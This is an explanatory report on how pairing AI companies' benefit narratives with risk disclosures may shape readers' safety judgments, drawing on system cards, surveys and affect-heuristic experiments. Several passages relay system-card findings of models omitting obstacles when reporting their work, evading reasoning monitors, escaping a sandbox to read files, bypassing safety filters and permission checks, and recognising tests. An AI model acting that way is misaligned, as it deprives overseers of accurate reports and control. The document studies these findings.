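# How pairing benefit narratives with risk disclosures shapes readers' judgments of AI developers

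## What would it mean for good news to distort a judgment of safety?

Companies that develop AI publish accounts of the good their products may do, such as new medicines or faster research. They also publish reports of what could go wrong, including tests their own systems failed. Legislators, regulators, journalists and members of the public may read both. Psychologists have asked whether favourable information about other technologies lowers people's estimates of the dangers. Does a reader who has just learned of an AI company's good works likewise become less exacting about its safety?

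Suppose a legislator's aide is writing a briefing on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in late November 2026. She starts with OpenAI's post of 24 November, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which reports that the models designed new proteins and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Proteins that bind to a chosen molecule are a common starting point for drugs. She then opens OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published a week earlier. A system card is a company's report on an AI model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards, released with the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), relays the card's main points, several of them unwelcome. OpenAI had seen the models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) decline, and had adjusted what they refuse. The models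 were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their own work. In some tests, one of them was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

The aide now has to write a line on whether OpenAI's safety practice is good enough. Good news would distort her judgment if she wrote a milder line because of the protein post, which contains no information about jailbreaks or honest reporting.

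A benefit narrative is a passage that describes good a technology does or may do. A risk disclosure is a passage in which a company reports harms its product has caused or might cause. Pairing means putting the two before the same reader, in one document or in documents released together. Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce harm, including testing, safeguards, security and incident handling. The aide's pairing is loose because a week separates the two texts. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), on a model for biology and drug discovery, pairs the two more closely, with one section on beneficial abilities and another on dangerous ones.

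### Three judgments inside the word "safe"

If someone asks the aide whether a model is safe, she could be answering any of three questions: how likely the model is to cause harm, how good the developer's safeguards are, or whether the risk is worth taking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in separating these questions. Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, risk mitigation reduces the risk, and risk evaluation determines whether it is acceptable.

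The words "risk" and "safe" can combine separate judgments about how likely a harm is, how large it would be, and whether the benefits outweigh it. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value, roughly its probability multiplied by its size. American drug law includes benefit in the meaning of "safe". According to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), every drug can have adverse effects, so a manufacturer demonstrates safety by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. The agency may accept a greater risk when patients have no other treatment, and is likely to accept less in a preventive drug for healthy people.

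That is a proper use of benefits. A drug damages the liver at the same rate whether or not a rival drug exists, but the lack of a rival affects whether the damage is worth risking. Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that nobody should consider a technology's risks apart from its benefits, and the point concerns acceptability in this sense. Hiding the protein post from the aide would therefore be a poor remedy, because she needs it to decide whether the risk is worth taking. But she should usually set it aside when she estimates how likely harm is or how good the safeguards are.

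*Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that debates become much clearer when participants commit to separating fact from value, but that a clean separation is often impossible. People's beliefs about the facts shape their values, and those values shape which facts they look for and how they interpret them. An aide who badly wants a cure may read the jailbreak results less closely. She may also judge risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about the technology, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic.

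### A worked example

Suppose that a release is acceptable if its benefit B is larger than the expected loss, which is the probability of harm p multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B > p × L

Suppose a release has a benefit B of 100 and a possible loss L of 1,000, measured on the same scale, and the probability p of that loss is 15%. The expected loss is 150, which exceeds the benefit, so the release is not acceptable. It would be acceptable only if p were below 10%.

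After reading the benefit narrative, one reader lowers her estimate of p from 15% to 8%, although nothing in the text bore on p. She compares an expected loss of 80 with a benefit of 100 and accepts the release by mistake. Another reader learns from the same kind of text that B is really 200, perhaps because the medicine treats a disease with no other treatment. He keeps p at 15%, compares an expected loss of 150 with 200, and correctly accepts the release. Both readers changed their verdict from no to yes after reading good news, so an experimenter would have to ask each for p to tell them apart.

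Safeguards affect p, which can be written as h × (1 − s), where h is the probability of harm if the developer had no safeguards and s is the share of that harm the safeguards prevent. With h at 30% and s at 50%, p is 15%. The mistaken reader could have reached 8% by underestimating the danger (h of 16%) or by overestimating the safeguards (s of about 73%). Only the second error would make her less demanding about safety practice.

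The mistake can do damage even when the verdict is right. Let B be 200, so that release is acceptable, and suppose the developer could instead delay release to add safeguards, which would lose 60 in benefit and halve p. At the true p of 15%, releasing now yields 200 − 150 = 50 and delaying yields 200 − 60 − 75 = 65, so the aide should press for the delay. If she believes p is 8%, the figures are 120 and 100, and she doesn't press for it. Her verdict on release is "acceptable" in both cases, so the verdict alone would not reveal the mistake. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that acceptable-risk problems are choices between alternatives, so no single number can express the acceptable risk for a society.

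The rule adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets which. According to the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*, leaving out fairness, prevention and rights has led to disputes over official accounts of risk. A reader could reject the release at B = 200, without any error of arithmetic, because the people exposed to the harm will never receive the medicine. The inequality is useful here only for locating where a belief went wrong.

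### When benefits are evidence about safeguards

The claim that benefits do not bear on safeguards does not hold when both depend on the same competence. A company that can run careful laboratory tests of its protein designs has access to capable biologists, who may also check whether its models could help someone make a pathogen. The aide would then have some reason to raise her estimate of s.

How far the result should move her depends on how strongly scientific skill and safety practice go together. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a developer has strong safeguards. If 60% of developers with strong safeguards could produce such a protein result and only 40% of those with weak ones could, the result should raise her estimate to 60%. If the two percentages are equal, her estimate should not change. If developers with weak safeguards produce such results more often,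 because they spend less time on testing, her estimate should fall. The inference is legitimate in form, but the good news by itself does not establish the empirical link that determines the size of the change.

In biology, the same evidence also bears on h, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI acknowledges in *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) that the capabilities that help scientists develop therapies also have implications for biological security. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card reports a score of 63.2% on a test of one beneficial ability, helping scientists troubleshoot and optimise laboratory work, against 55.8% for the general model GPT-5.5. Its hazard tests include one on finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols, built from 52 protocols with three questions each. Another hazard test asks the model to pick which of five candidate proteins binds to its target, and OpenAI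 proposed 50% correct as the threshold for concern. Five months later, protein binding was the good news in the aide's first document. Designing binding proteins is a different task from recognising them, but the two are plainly related.

An aide who understood that might be stricter after reading the protein post than before. If she raised h from 30% to 40% and left s at 50%, p would rise from 15% to 20%. Distortion is therefore a change in the judged likelihood of harm or quality of safeguards that the content of the benefit narrative does not support. A change in either direction does not by itself show distortion.

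### Leniency and discrimination

The example so far has only one developer, but a regulator or journalist compares several. Good news could distort their judgments in two ways. It could increase their leniency, which is the tendency to judge every developer's safety practice favourably. It could also reduce their discrimination, which here means the ability to tell strong safety practice from weak.

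The distinction comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical framework from sensory psychology. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* explains that researchers now also apply it to false news. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* gives three reasons why people accept false claims: they cannot tell true from false, they set a low bar for accepting any claim, or they favour claims that suit their own side. For AI developers, let H be the share of strong developers that a reader judges adequate, and F the share of weak ones. The reader's discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the reader's threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means the reader is better at telling strong developers from weak ones, and a lower c means the reader is more lenient.

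These invented figures show how the two come apart:

| Reader | Strong developers passed (H) | Weak developers passed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the good news | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| After, more lenient | 90% | 47% | 1.36 | −0.60 |
| After, worse at discriminating | 68% | 45% | 0.59 | −0.17 |

Both of the later readers pass nearly half of the weak developers. If strong and weak developers are equally common, the lenient reader's overall pass rate rises from 55% to about 69%, which a survey of trust would detect. The reader who discriminates worse has lost more than half of her ability to tell good practice from bad, but her pass rate rises only from 55% to about 57%, so her average opinion of the industry has hardly changed.

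Experiments on other subjects show that discrimination and threshold can change separately. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* also reports that people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking discriminated better without being more or less inclined to accept claims in general. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested training in spotting AI-generated images. The analysts' discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36, with no statistically significant shift in their threshold. Training can also shift the threshold without improving discrimination. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* checked for a general drift towards disbelief because earlier studies had found that such training may lead people to judge any statement false.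 Similarly, a risk disclosure that turned readers against every developer alike would not improve their judgment.

This is why a rise in trust does not by itself show an error. Anthropic (2026), another AI developer, published a survey of 51,993 Americans in which 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. Independent experts got 43%. Curing diseases was among the top three hopes for AI for 48% of respondents. From so low a base, some developers may deserve more trust than they get, and a reader who moves up after a benefit narrative may be moving towards the truth. (The survey asked about decisions in general, which is broader than safety practice.)

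To call a shift in readers' judgments an error, a researcher needs an independent measure of which developers are strong on safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is one attempt to provide it. The paper scores companies' policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find them. One developer got 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the phrase. These scores measure written policies, and a company's conduct may be better or worse.

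### Comparisons that could isolate an effect

Four groups of readers, each with the same risk disclosure, would be enough to start:

- One group reads the risk disclosure alone, which gives a baseline.
- Another reads the benefit narrative and then the risk disclosure. The difference from the baseline is the whole change that the good news produces, legitimate or not.
- Another reads the same two texts in reversed order. If the change shrinks, it depends on meeting the benefits first.
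- The last reads the two texts in separate documents. If the change persists, moving the benefits elsewhere will not remove it.

Half of each group should read about strong safety practices and half about weak ones, since otherwise the experiment cannot measure how well readers tell them apart. Readers should also rate separately how likely harm is, how good the safeguards are and how acceptable the risk is.

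The baseline may itself be inaccurate. The designers of an Australian medicine leaflet, described in *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, put benefits at the start of the section on side effects. Consumers often overestimate risks that a leaflet describes only in words, so the designers expected this placement to lead to more balanced decisions, partly through its effect on readers' feelings. People who read about AI risks alone may overestimate them too, in which case the good news would correct their estimate of p, even if only by luck.

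## How do AI companies arrange benefits and risks in what they publish?

An experiment on pairing benefits with risks should use texts that resemble what companies publish. Companies divide benefits and risks among several kinds of document. These have different readers, and some put benefits first while others put risks first.

Companies announce a new model in a launch post, a web page they write mainly for customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price in its fourth paragraph. The accompanying system card suits readers who want to check the model, such as researchers, regulators and corporate buyers. Anthropic's home page links to the announcement and the card separately, beneath a short text praising the model.

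A safety framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous abilities in its models, and Anthropic's main one is the Responsible Scaling Policy. A risk report applies such a policy to the company's models as of a particular date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes numbered claims that catastrophic harm from misbehaving models is unlikely or that safeguards would probably limit it. Specialists and regulators are the most likely readers of both kinds of document.

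Annual responsible-AI reports, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Report, describe a whole company's principles and oversight rather than one model. A public benefit report tells the public about the good a company has set out to do. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take its progress on faith. Anthropic also has a web page about benefits alone, covering health, science, education and economic mobility. A company that sells shares to the public also files a prospectus, such as the one ABC News reported on in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

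Executives also write essays for a general audience. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described what could go right with AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In the first essay, he explained why he had mostly written about risks. One reason was that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list benefits, or seem to be distracting people from the dangers.

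### One company, five documents

Anthropic publishes most of these types, so comparing its documents shows how the arrangement varies by type within one company. The table compares five from 2026, including two launch posts. The system card is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic released version 5.2 ten weeks later, but the table uses the 5.1 card because it can be compared with a launch post for the same model. The shares are rough estimates based on headings and tables of contents.

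| Document | What comes first | Share of the text | Where the risks are | How specific | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch posts, Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Performance and achievements | Safety has one heading of six (5.1) and one of eight (5.2) | Further down the page, with full tests in a separate card | Achievements have counts and times | Anthropic and prerelease testers |
| System card, Fable 5.1 | Tests for catastrophic risk | 65% risk and safety, 21% capabilities, 14% model welfare | Same document | Rates and scores, with some verdicts in words | Mostly Anthropic, with some outside testers |
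| Risk Report | Risks | No heading on benefits in the misalignment chapter | Same document | Numbered claims, with likelihoods in words | Anthropic, with a review by its own model, Claude |
| Public Benefit Report | Benefits, in the foreword | Six pages on safety goals, six on other goals | Same document | Benefits in the foreword have places and counts | Closing commentary by the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

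This small sample was chosen by hand and comes from a single developer, so it cannot show what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta do. For example, the Anthropic card has a general chapter on capabilities, not a separate section on beneficial abilities like the one in OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 card.

The system card's 40 pages on capabilities are mostly scores on tests of coding, reasoning and office work, which don't by themselves benefit anyone. Health and the life sciences, the usual subjects of benefit narratives, appear on about seven pages. The chapter on model welfare is about whether the model itself might have interests that matter, which is neither a benefit nor a risk in the sense used here.

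Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* divides its goals evenly between safety and other subjects, but this does not mean that half of the report consists of risk disclosures. The first goal listed on the report's web page, "The technical problems of AI safety are solved," is an aim written in the present tense, and a hurried reader could take it for a result.

The launch post and the system card for Fable 5.1 give very different first impressions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) opens by saying that the models are the world's most advanced for coding and knowledge work and offer an early glimpse of what AI will contribute to science. Safety comes after the sections on performance and scientific research. The card's summary also begins with a sentence of praise, but it turns to risk within a page. There Anthropic reports that the model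 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also reports that it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. An external tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

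Anthropic placed benefits and risks even closer together in its launch post for the earlier Claude Fable 5. It reported that a model trained by Mythos 5 outperformed one a hundred times larger that had been published in the journal *Science*. In the next paragraph, on alignment, it described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, and referred readers to the system card for the full assessment. Feedback from early customers follows.

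These layouts match conditions in the experiment proposed above. A launch post puts benefits before risks in one text, a system card puts risks before capabilities, and someone who reads a benefits page and then a card sees benefits and risks separately. Each layout probably has different readers, since a card of more than 200 pages takes far more time and knowledge to read than a web page. An effect found only in the benefits-first condition would therefore matter most for customers, journalists in a hurry and the public.

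### How much a specific claim tells the reader

Anthropic's benefit claims are often very specific. According to Anthropic, the 5.2 models solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The Public Benefit Report describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, which used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

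An hour instead of a day is a direct measure of time saved, but 25,000 is the size of the outbreak. The benefit there depends on what the clinics do with the information, and the foreword mentions only that they can anticipate and plan for future surges. A reader who remembers "Claude" and "25,000 pneumonia cases" may credit the model with more than Anthropic claimed.

Risk figures can mislead in the same way. In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety filters or launched helper programs with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The number of incidents depends on how many responses were monitored, and just under 0.01% of ten million would be nearly a thousand. Readers also need to know how serious each incident was, and Anthropic adds that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal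 of its own.

A percentage may also show how often an effect occurs but omit its direction and size. Anthropic's researchers score transcripts of behavioural tests for evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognises it is being tested. For Mythos 5.2, this awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour.

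The published 43% does not show whether the tests understate misbehaviour in ordinary use. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts where it acts on its suspicion of a test and in 3% of the others. The tests would then find misbehaviour in 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 3%, or about 2.1% of transcripts, while the rate in ordinary use, where the model suspects nothing, would be 3%. If suspicion made no difference, the tests could also find 2.1%, and the rate in ordinary use would be the same.

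Overall verdicts are harder to check than individual scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the newer model falls short of the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that outsiders can't tell what score would have crossed it. He disputes Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold for autonomy. He could do so because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had just published an estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He also thinks Anthropic's informal way of judging thresholds usually leads to good decisions.

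The developer does most of the testing behind these documents. Anthropic ran most of the 5.1 evaluations in-house, although METR's findings on automated AI research were consistent with the company's. The Public Benefit Report closes with commentary, rather than an audit, from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The trustees are not allowed to hold company stock directly, but the trust is still part of the company's governance.

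Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests.

Where a company puts a finding can also determine whether readers take it as good news. For the 5.2 card, Anthropic had teams of people use the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to the results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants in that task thought finishing it within 16 hours would have been impossible without the model. The card treats this as evidence about biological threats, but a launch post could use it to promote the model. The card also gives the result's limits, including that no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

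### Evidence from more companies

Two reviews cover many more companies, though neither directly measures the balance of benefits and risks. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that anyone can download and run. They searched each model's card for words from a US government list of AI risks. Nearly all of the models (99.6%) had a card, and 75.2% had fields specifically about safety. The cards for 288 models included terms about information security, 256 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and 183 about harmful bias.

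A word count includes every mention of a topic, even an uninformative one. Chae and colleagues examined the content and found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions that made the model less safe. They also note that model cards have largely emphasised performance, while sections on risks and limitations have stayed optional and often underdeveloped. Anthropic's system card, by contrast, emphasises risks and limitations more than performance.

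The model's developer was the best predictor of how much safety content a card contained. Cards from Meta and Google had more of the safety terms, and those for Alibaba's Qwen models had fewer. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. House style apparently matters a great deal, which is a strong reason not to generalise from Anthropic's documents to the industry.

The other review covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* examined disclosures by 110 companies, including six hyperscalers, which operate the largest data centres. Just Capital, a non-profit, ranks companies on responsible business practice and chose most of the other 104 because they rank highly, so the results probably overstate how much companies in general disclose. Two of the six hyperscalers published a dedicated AI transparency report.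 Of all 110 companies, 37 mentioned privacy and data protection, 27 mentioned human oversight, and only 16 mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation.

In March 2026, Just Capital also asked 2,012 American adults to rank AI issues by priority. The top three were protecting personal data, keeping humans in charge, and preventing harm, deception and manipulation. Respondents ranked using AI for advances in health, education and engineering above concerns about jobs and the environment. The sample was not random, so the ranking is only a rough guide. If it is right, people want to read about both benefits and safeguards, and few companies write about the safeguards people care about most.

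### What the rules require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Covered developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and the report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report, and disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

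Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models send the EU's AI Office a report on each of those models, justifying their judgment that its most serious risks are acceptable. The public may see only a summary. The Act itself requires developers to document the tasks a model is meant to perform.

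Neither regime requires a benefit narrative. An intended use, such as helping programmers find errors, is narrower than a claim that the model has made software safer. Both regimes also leave out many models. Chae and colleagues point out that the regimes' risk-disclosure duties mainly apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California.

The Hiroshima Process reporting framework covers benefits as well as risks. The G7 countries started the process, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs the framework. Companies can volunteer to answer its questionnaire, which has seven sections. Most of it concerns risk, security and governance, but the last section is about advancing human and global interests, including through work on health, education and climate change. A company that answers every section therefore pairs benefits with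 risks, and the risks come first.

Company law can also require companies to report on benefits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a status that it says requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests with the benefit to the wider public. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such companies to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit. The statement must also cover the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, so it can discuss harms but doesn't have to list them.

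None of these rules governs how developers balance benefits against risks. A developer can meet all of them while putting its achievements at the top of the launch post and its test failures on page 90 of the card. American drug advertisements, by contrast, must give risks and benefits comparable prominence. California's ban on misleading statements could apply to a false reassurance about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't regulate the order or proportion in which developers present true statements.

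### The charge of safetywashing

Critics of AI companies sometimes use the word "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of safety that improves a company's image more than its conduct. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used the word more narrowly to mean presenting an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. They combined many language models' scores on standard ability tests into one overall measure, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. Many followed it closely, so a developer could expect a more capable model to score better on those tests even if nobody had worked on safety.

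A model's score on a test of factual accuracy can rise even when it gives more false answers. Suppose a test subtracts wrong answers from right ones. An older model answers 60 of 100 questions and declines the rest, with 50 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 40. A newer model knows more and answers 80, with 62 right and 18 wrong, for a score of 44. A company that published only the scores could present the newer model as more honest, even though it gave nearly twice as many false answers.

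The 5.1 system card gives readers some protection against mistaking ability for safety. Anthropic reports that the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. Several other safety results also got worse while abilities improved. The model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 in an automated audit. The card's summary leads with these results, which would be unlikely if the card were written purely to pass off ability as safety. The 2024 finding is still a good reason to ask whether greater ability alone could explain any safety score.

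Defenders of benefit narratives can reply that a report on a useful product must explain what the product is for. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed model cards in 2019, gave intended use its own section. Readers need this information to judge whether the developer ran the right tests, because a model for laboratory biology needs different tests from a model for customer service.

The reply justifies publishing more than a bare list of dangers, but not every way of combining benefits with risks. A regulator can work out which tests to look for from a phrase as short as "Coding, and laboratory research by vetted biologists." Two solved problems in black hole physics may help her decide what the model is worth, but they are almost no help in judging whether its safeguards would stop someone who wanted to make a pathogen.

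## Why might reading about benefits lower the risk a reader perceives?

News of an AI model's achievements in physics or medicine could make the model seem less dangerous. When people rate a list of activities or technologies, they tend to rate the ones they consider more useful as less risky. *A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found this pattern with two measures and linked it to each person's overall evaluation of the activity.

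The pattern is puzzling because risk and benefit probably go together in the world. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that an activity low in benefit is unlikely to be high in risk, because society would forbid activities with high risk and little benefit. Suppose risk and benefit were unrelated among all the things people might invent, and governments banned those that were both dangerous and useless. The dangerous inventions still in use would all be useful, while only some of the safe ones would be, so risk and benefit would tend to rise together. Finucane and colleagues present this positive relationship as a hypothesis rather than a measurement.

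### When the inverse relationship appears

Some studies do not find the inverse relationship at all. In 1978 Fischhoff and four colleagues had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judge 30 activities and technologies. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online. Some participants rated only the risk of dying and others rated only the benefits to society, with instructions to ignore the other side. Neither study found a significant relationship. In the newer one, surgery scored 75 for benefit and 45 for risk, while food colouring scored 17 for both. (Finucane and colleagues cite the 1978 study as an example of the inverse relationship, which does not fit Fox-Glassman and Weber's account of it.)

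Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, also had separate groups rate risk and benefit, and got the opposite result. They surveyed 602 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35 about 64 activities. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.86 when different people gave the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both. A correlation of −1 means a perfect inverse linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

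The choice of activities probably explains part of the disagreement. The Swedish list included both taking ecstasy and reading a book. Taking ecstasy is probably riskier and less beneficial than reading, so a negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings across such a list is not a sign of error. The instructions also differed, since only the American participants were told to ignore benefits when rating risks.

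Surveys about AI also find the inverse relationship. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), perceived risk and benefit correlated at −0.52 across statements about AI's future. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports correlations of −0.50 for a Chinese sample and −0.34 for a German one, though the German correlation fell just short of statistical significance. These figures have the same weakness as the Swedish ones, because some uses of AI may actually be both more dangerous and less useful than others. Researchers have to change what people read to find out whether reading about benefits lowers perceived risk.

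### The affect heuristic, step by step

Finucane and colleagues trace the affect heuristic to the good and bad feelings that people's mental images of things carry. People consult the sum of those feelings when they need a judgment. Applied to the legislator's aide and OpenAI's protein post, the heuristic would work as follows:

1. The aide reads that the models designed proteins that might lead to drugs.
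2. Her mental picture of the models becomes more pleasant.
3. Someone asks her how risky the models are. A careful answer would take work, since she would have to recall the jailbreak results and consider how likely each kind of misuse is.
4. Her overall feeling about the models comes to mind at once, so she answers from that. Because the feeling has improved, she gives a lower figure.

Reading about the proteins can influence her answer without her noticing. The affect heuristic saves effort, and Finucane and colleagues expect people to rely on it most when a judgment is complex or their mental resources are limited.

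The same mechanism should produce four effects. Judged risk should fall after news of high benefit and rise after news of low benefit, while judged benefit should fall after news of high risk and rise after news of low risk. The first effect matters most for benefit narratives, but the other three are useful for testing the theory.

### Two experiments from 2000

If people rely on feelings to save effort, hurrying them should strengthen the inverse relationship. Finucane and colleagues tested this with 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia, who rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on a seven-point scale. Half the students could take as long as they liked. The others saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered.

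The researchers calculated a correlation between risk and benefit ratings for each student across 21 of the items, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a borderline significant difference. They also calculated a correlation for each item across students, which avoids comparing items as different as ecstasy and reading. These correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Among the hurried students, those who saw more benefit in alcoholic drinks also saw much less risk in them (−0.71). Among the others, the two ratings were practically unrelated (0.07).

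Students under time pressure spent about 4.4 seconds on each risk rating, and those without it spent about 5.5 seconds, so the experiment compared very quick judgments with slightly slower ones. Its results may apply to a customer skimming a launch post, but an official who spends a week on a system card makes judgments under very different conditions.

The second experiment tests the effect of benefit narratives more directly. Students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. The researchers assigned each student one kind of text, describing either high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. For example, the high-benefit text on nuclear power said that it does not depend on oil imports and could meet growing demand for electricity.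 The instructions acknowledged that the technologies also had risks (or benefits, for students reading about risks) but said the text would not cover them. The four groups total 219 students, although the paper describes a sample of 213.

Students who read that nuclear power was low in risk lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text covered only safety. The study made 12 such comparisons, across three technologies and four kinds of text. In ten of them, the average rating of the quality that the text didn't mention moved in the predicted direction. The two exceptions were the texts that described nuclear power and food preservatives as low in benefit.

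Individual students were much less consistent. The 219 students each judged three technologies, for a total of 657 cases. In half of these cases, the text moved the rating of the quality it described in the intended direction. In 45% of that half, the rating of the unmentioned quality moved as predicted, while in 31% it stayed the same and in 23% it moved the opposite way. Across all 657 cases, the figures were 34%, 44% and 22%.

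The 45% covers all four kinds of text, and only cases in which the text had already worked, so it is not the share of readers whom benefit information misleads. Some ratings would also have moved in the predicted direction by chance, just as 23% moved in the opposite direction. Overall, predicted movements outnumbered contrary ones by about three to two, and the most common response was no change.

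### The replication

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with the original texts and far more people. They registered their plans in advance and analysed answers from 1,552 participants, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom.

They first repeated the original analysis of the 12 comparisons, measuring how far each text shifted readers' ratings of the quality it described, either risk or benefit, and how far it shifted their ratings of the other. The two shifts correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, compared with −0.75 in the original study.

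Efendic and colleagues then used a mixed-effects model, a stricter method than counting how many ratings moved in the predicted direction. Counting treats a shift of one point the same as a shift of five, and treats three answers from one person as if they came from three people. The model estimates the size of the average shift while allowing for differences between people and between technologies, and it adjusts for people's initial ratings. In this analysis, people who read that one quality was high ended up rating the other 1.15 points lower than people who read that it was low (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.27).

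That figure averages over risk texts and benefit texts, which had very different effects:

| What participants read | Rating of the unmentioned quality | Predicted change | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The low-benefit texts did not raise judged risk, although participants had evidently read them, because benefit ratings fell considerably. Efendic and colleagues suggest that low benefit may provoke less feeling than risk does, or that participants sensed that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

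The high-benefit row is the best experimental evidence so far that a benefit narrative can lower perceived risk, but something other than the benefit information may have caused part of the 0.62-point change. Neither experiment had a group that read an irrelevant text, so nobody knows how much ratings change when people simply give them a second time. Any such change should affect both kinds of benefit text, so comparing them gives a better estimate, which is 0.48 points on the ten-point scale. The same comparison for the risk texts gives 1.75 points, so information about benefits changed judged risk only about a quarter as much as information about risks changed judged benefit.

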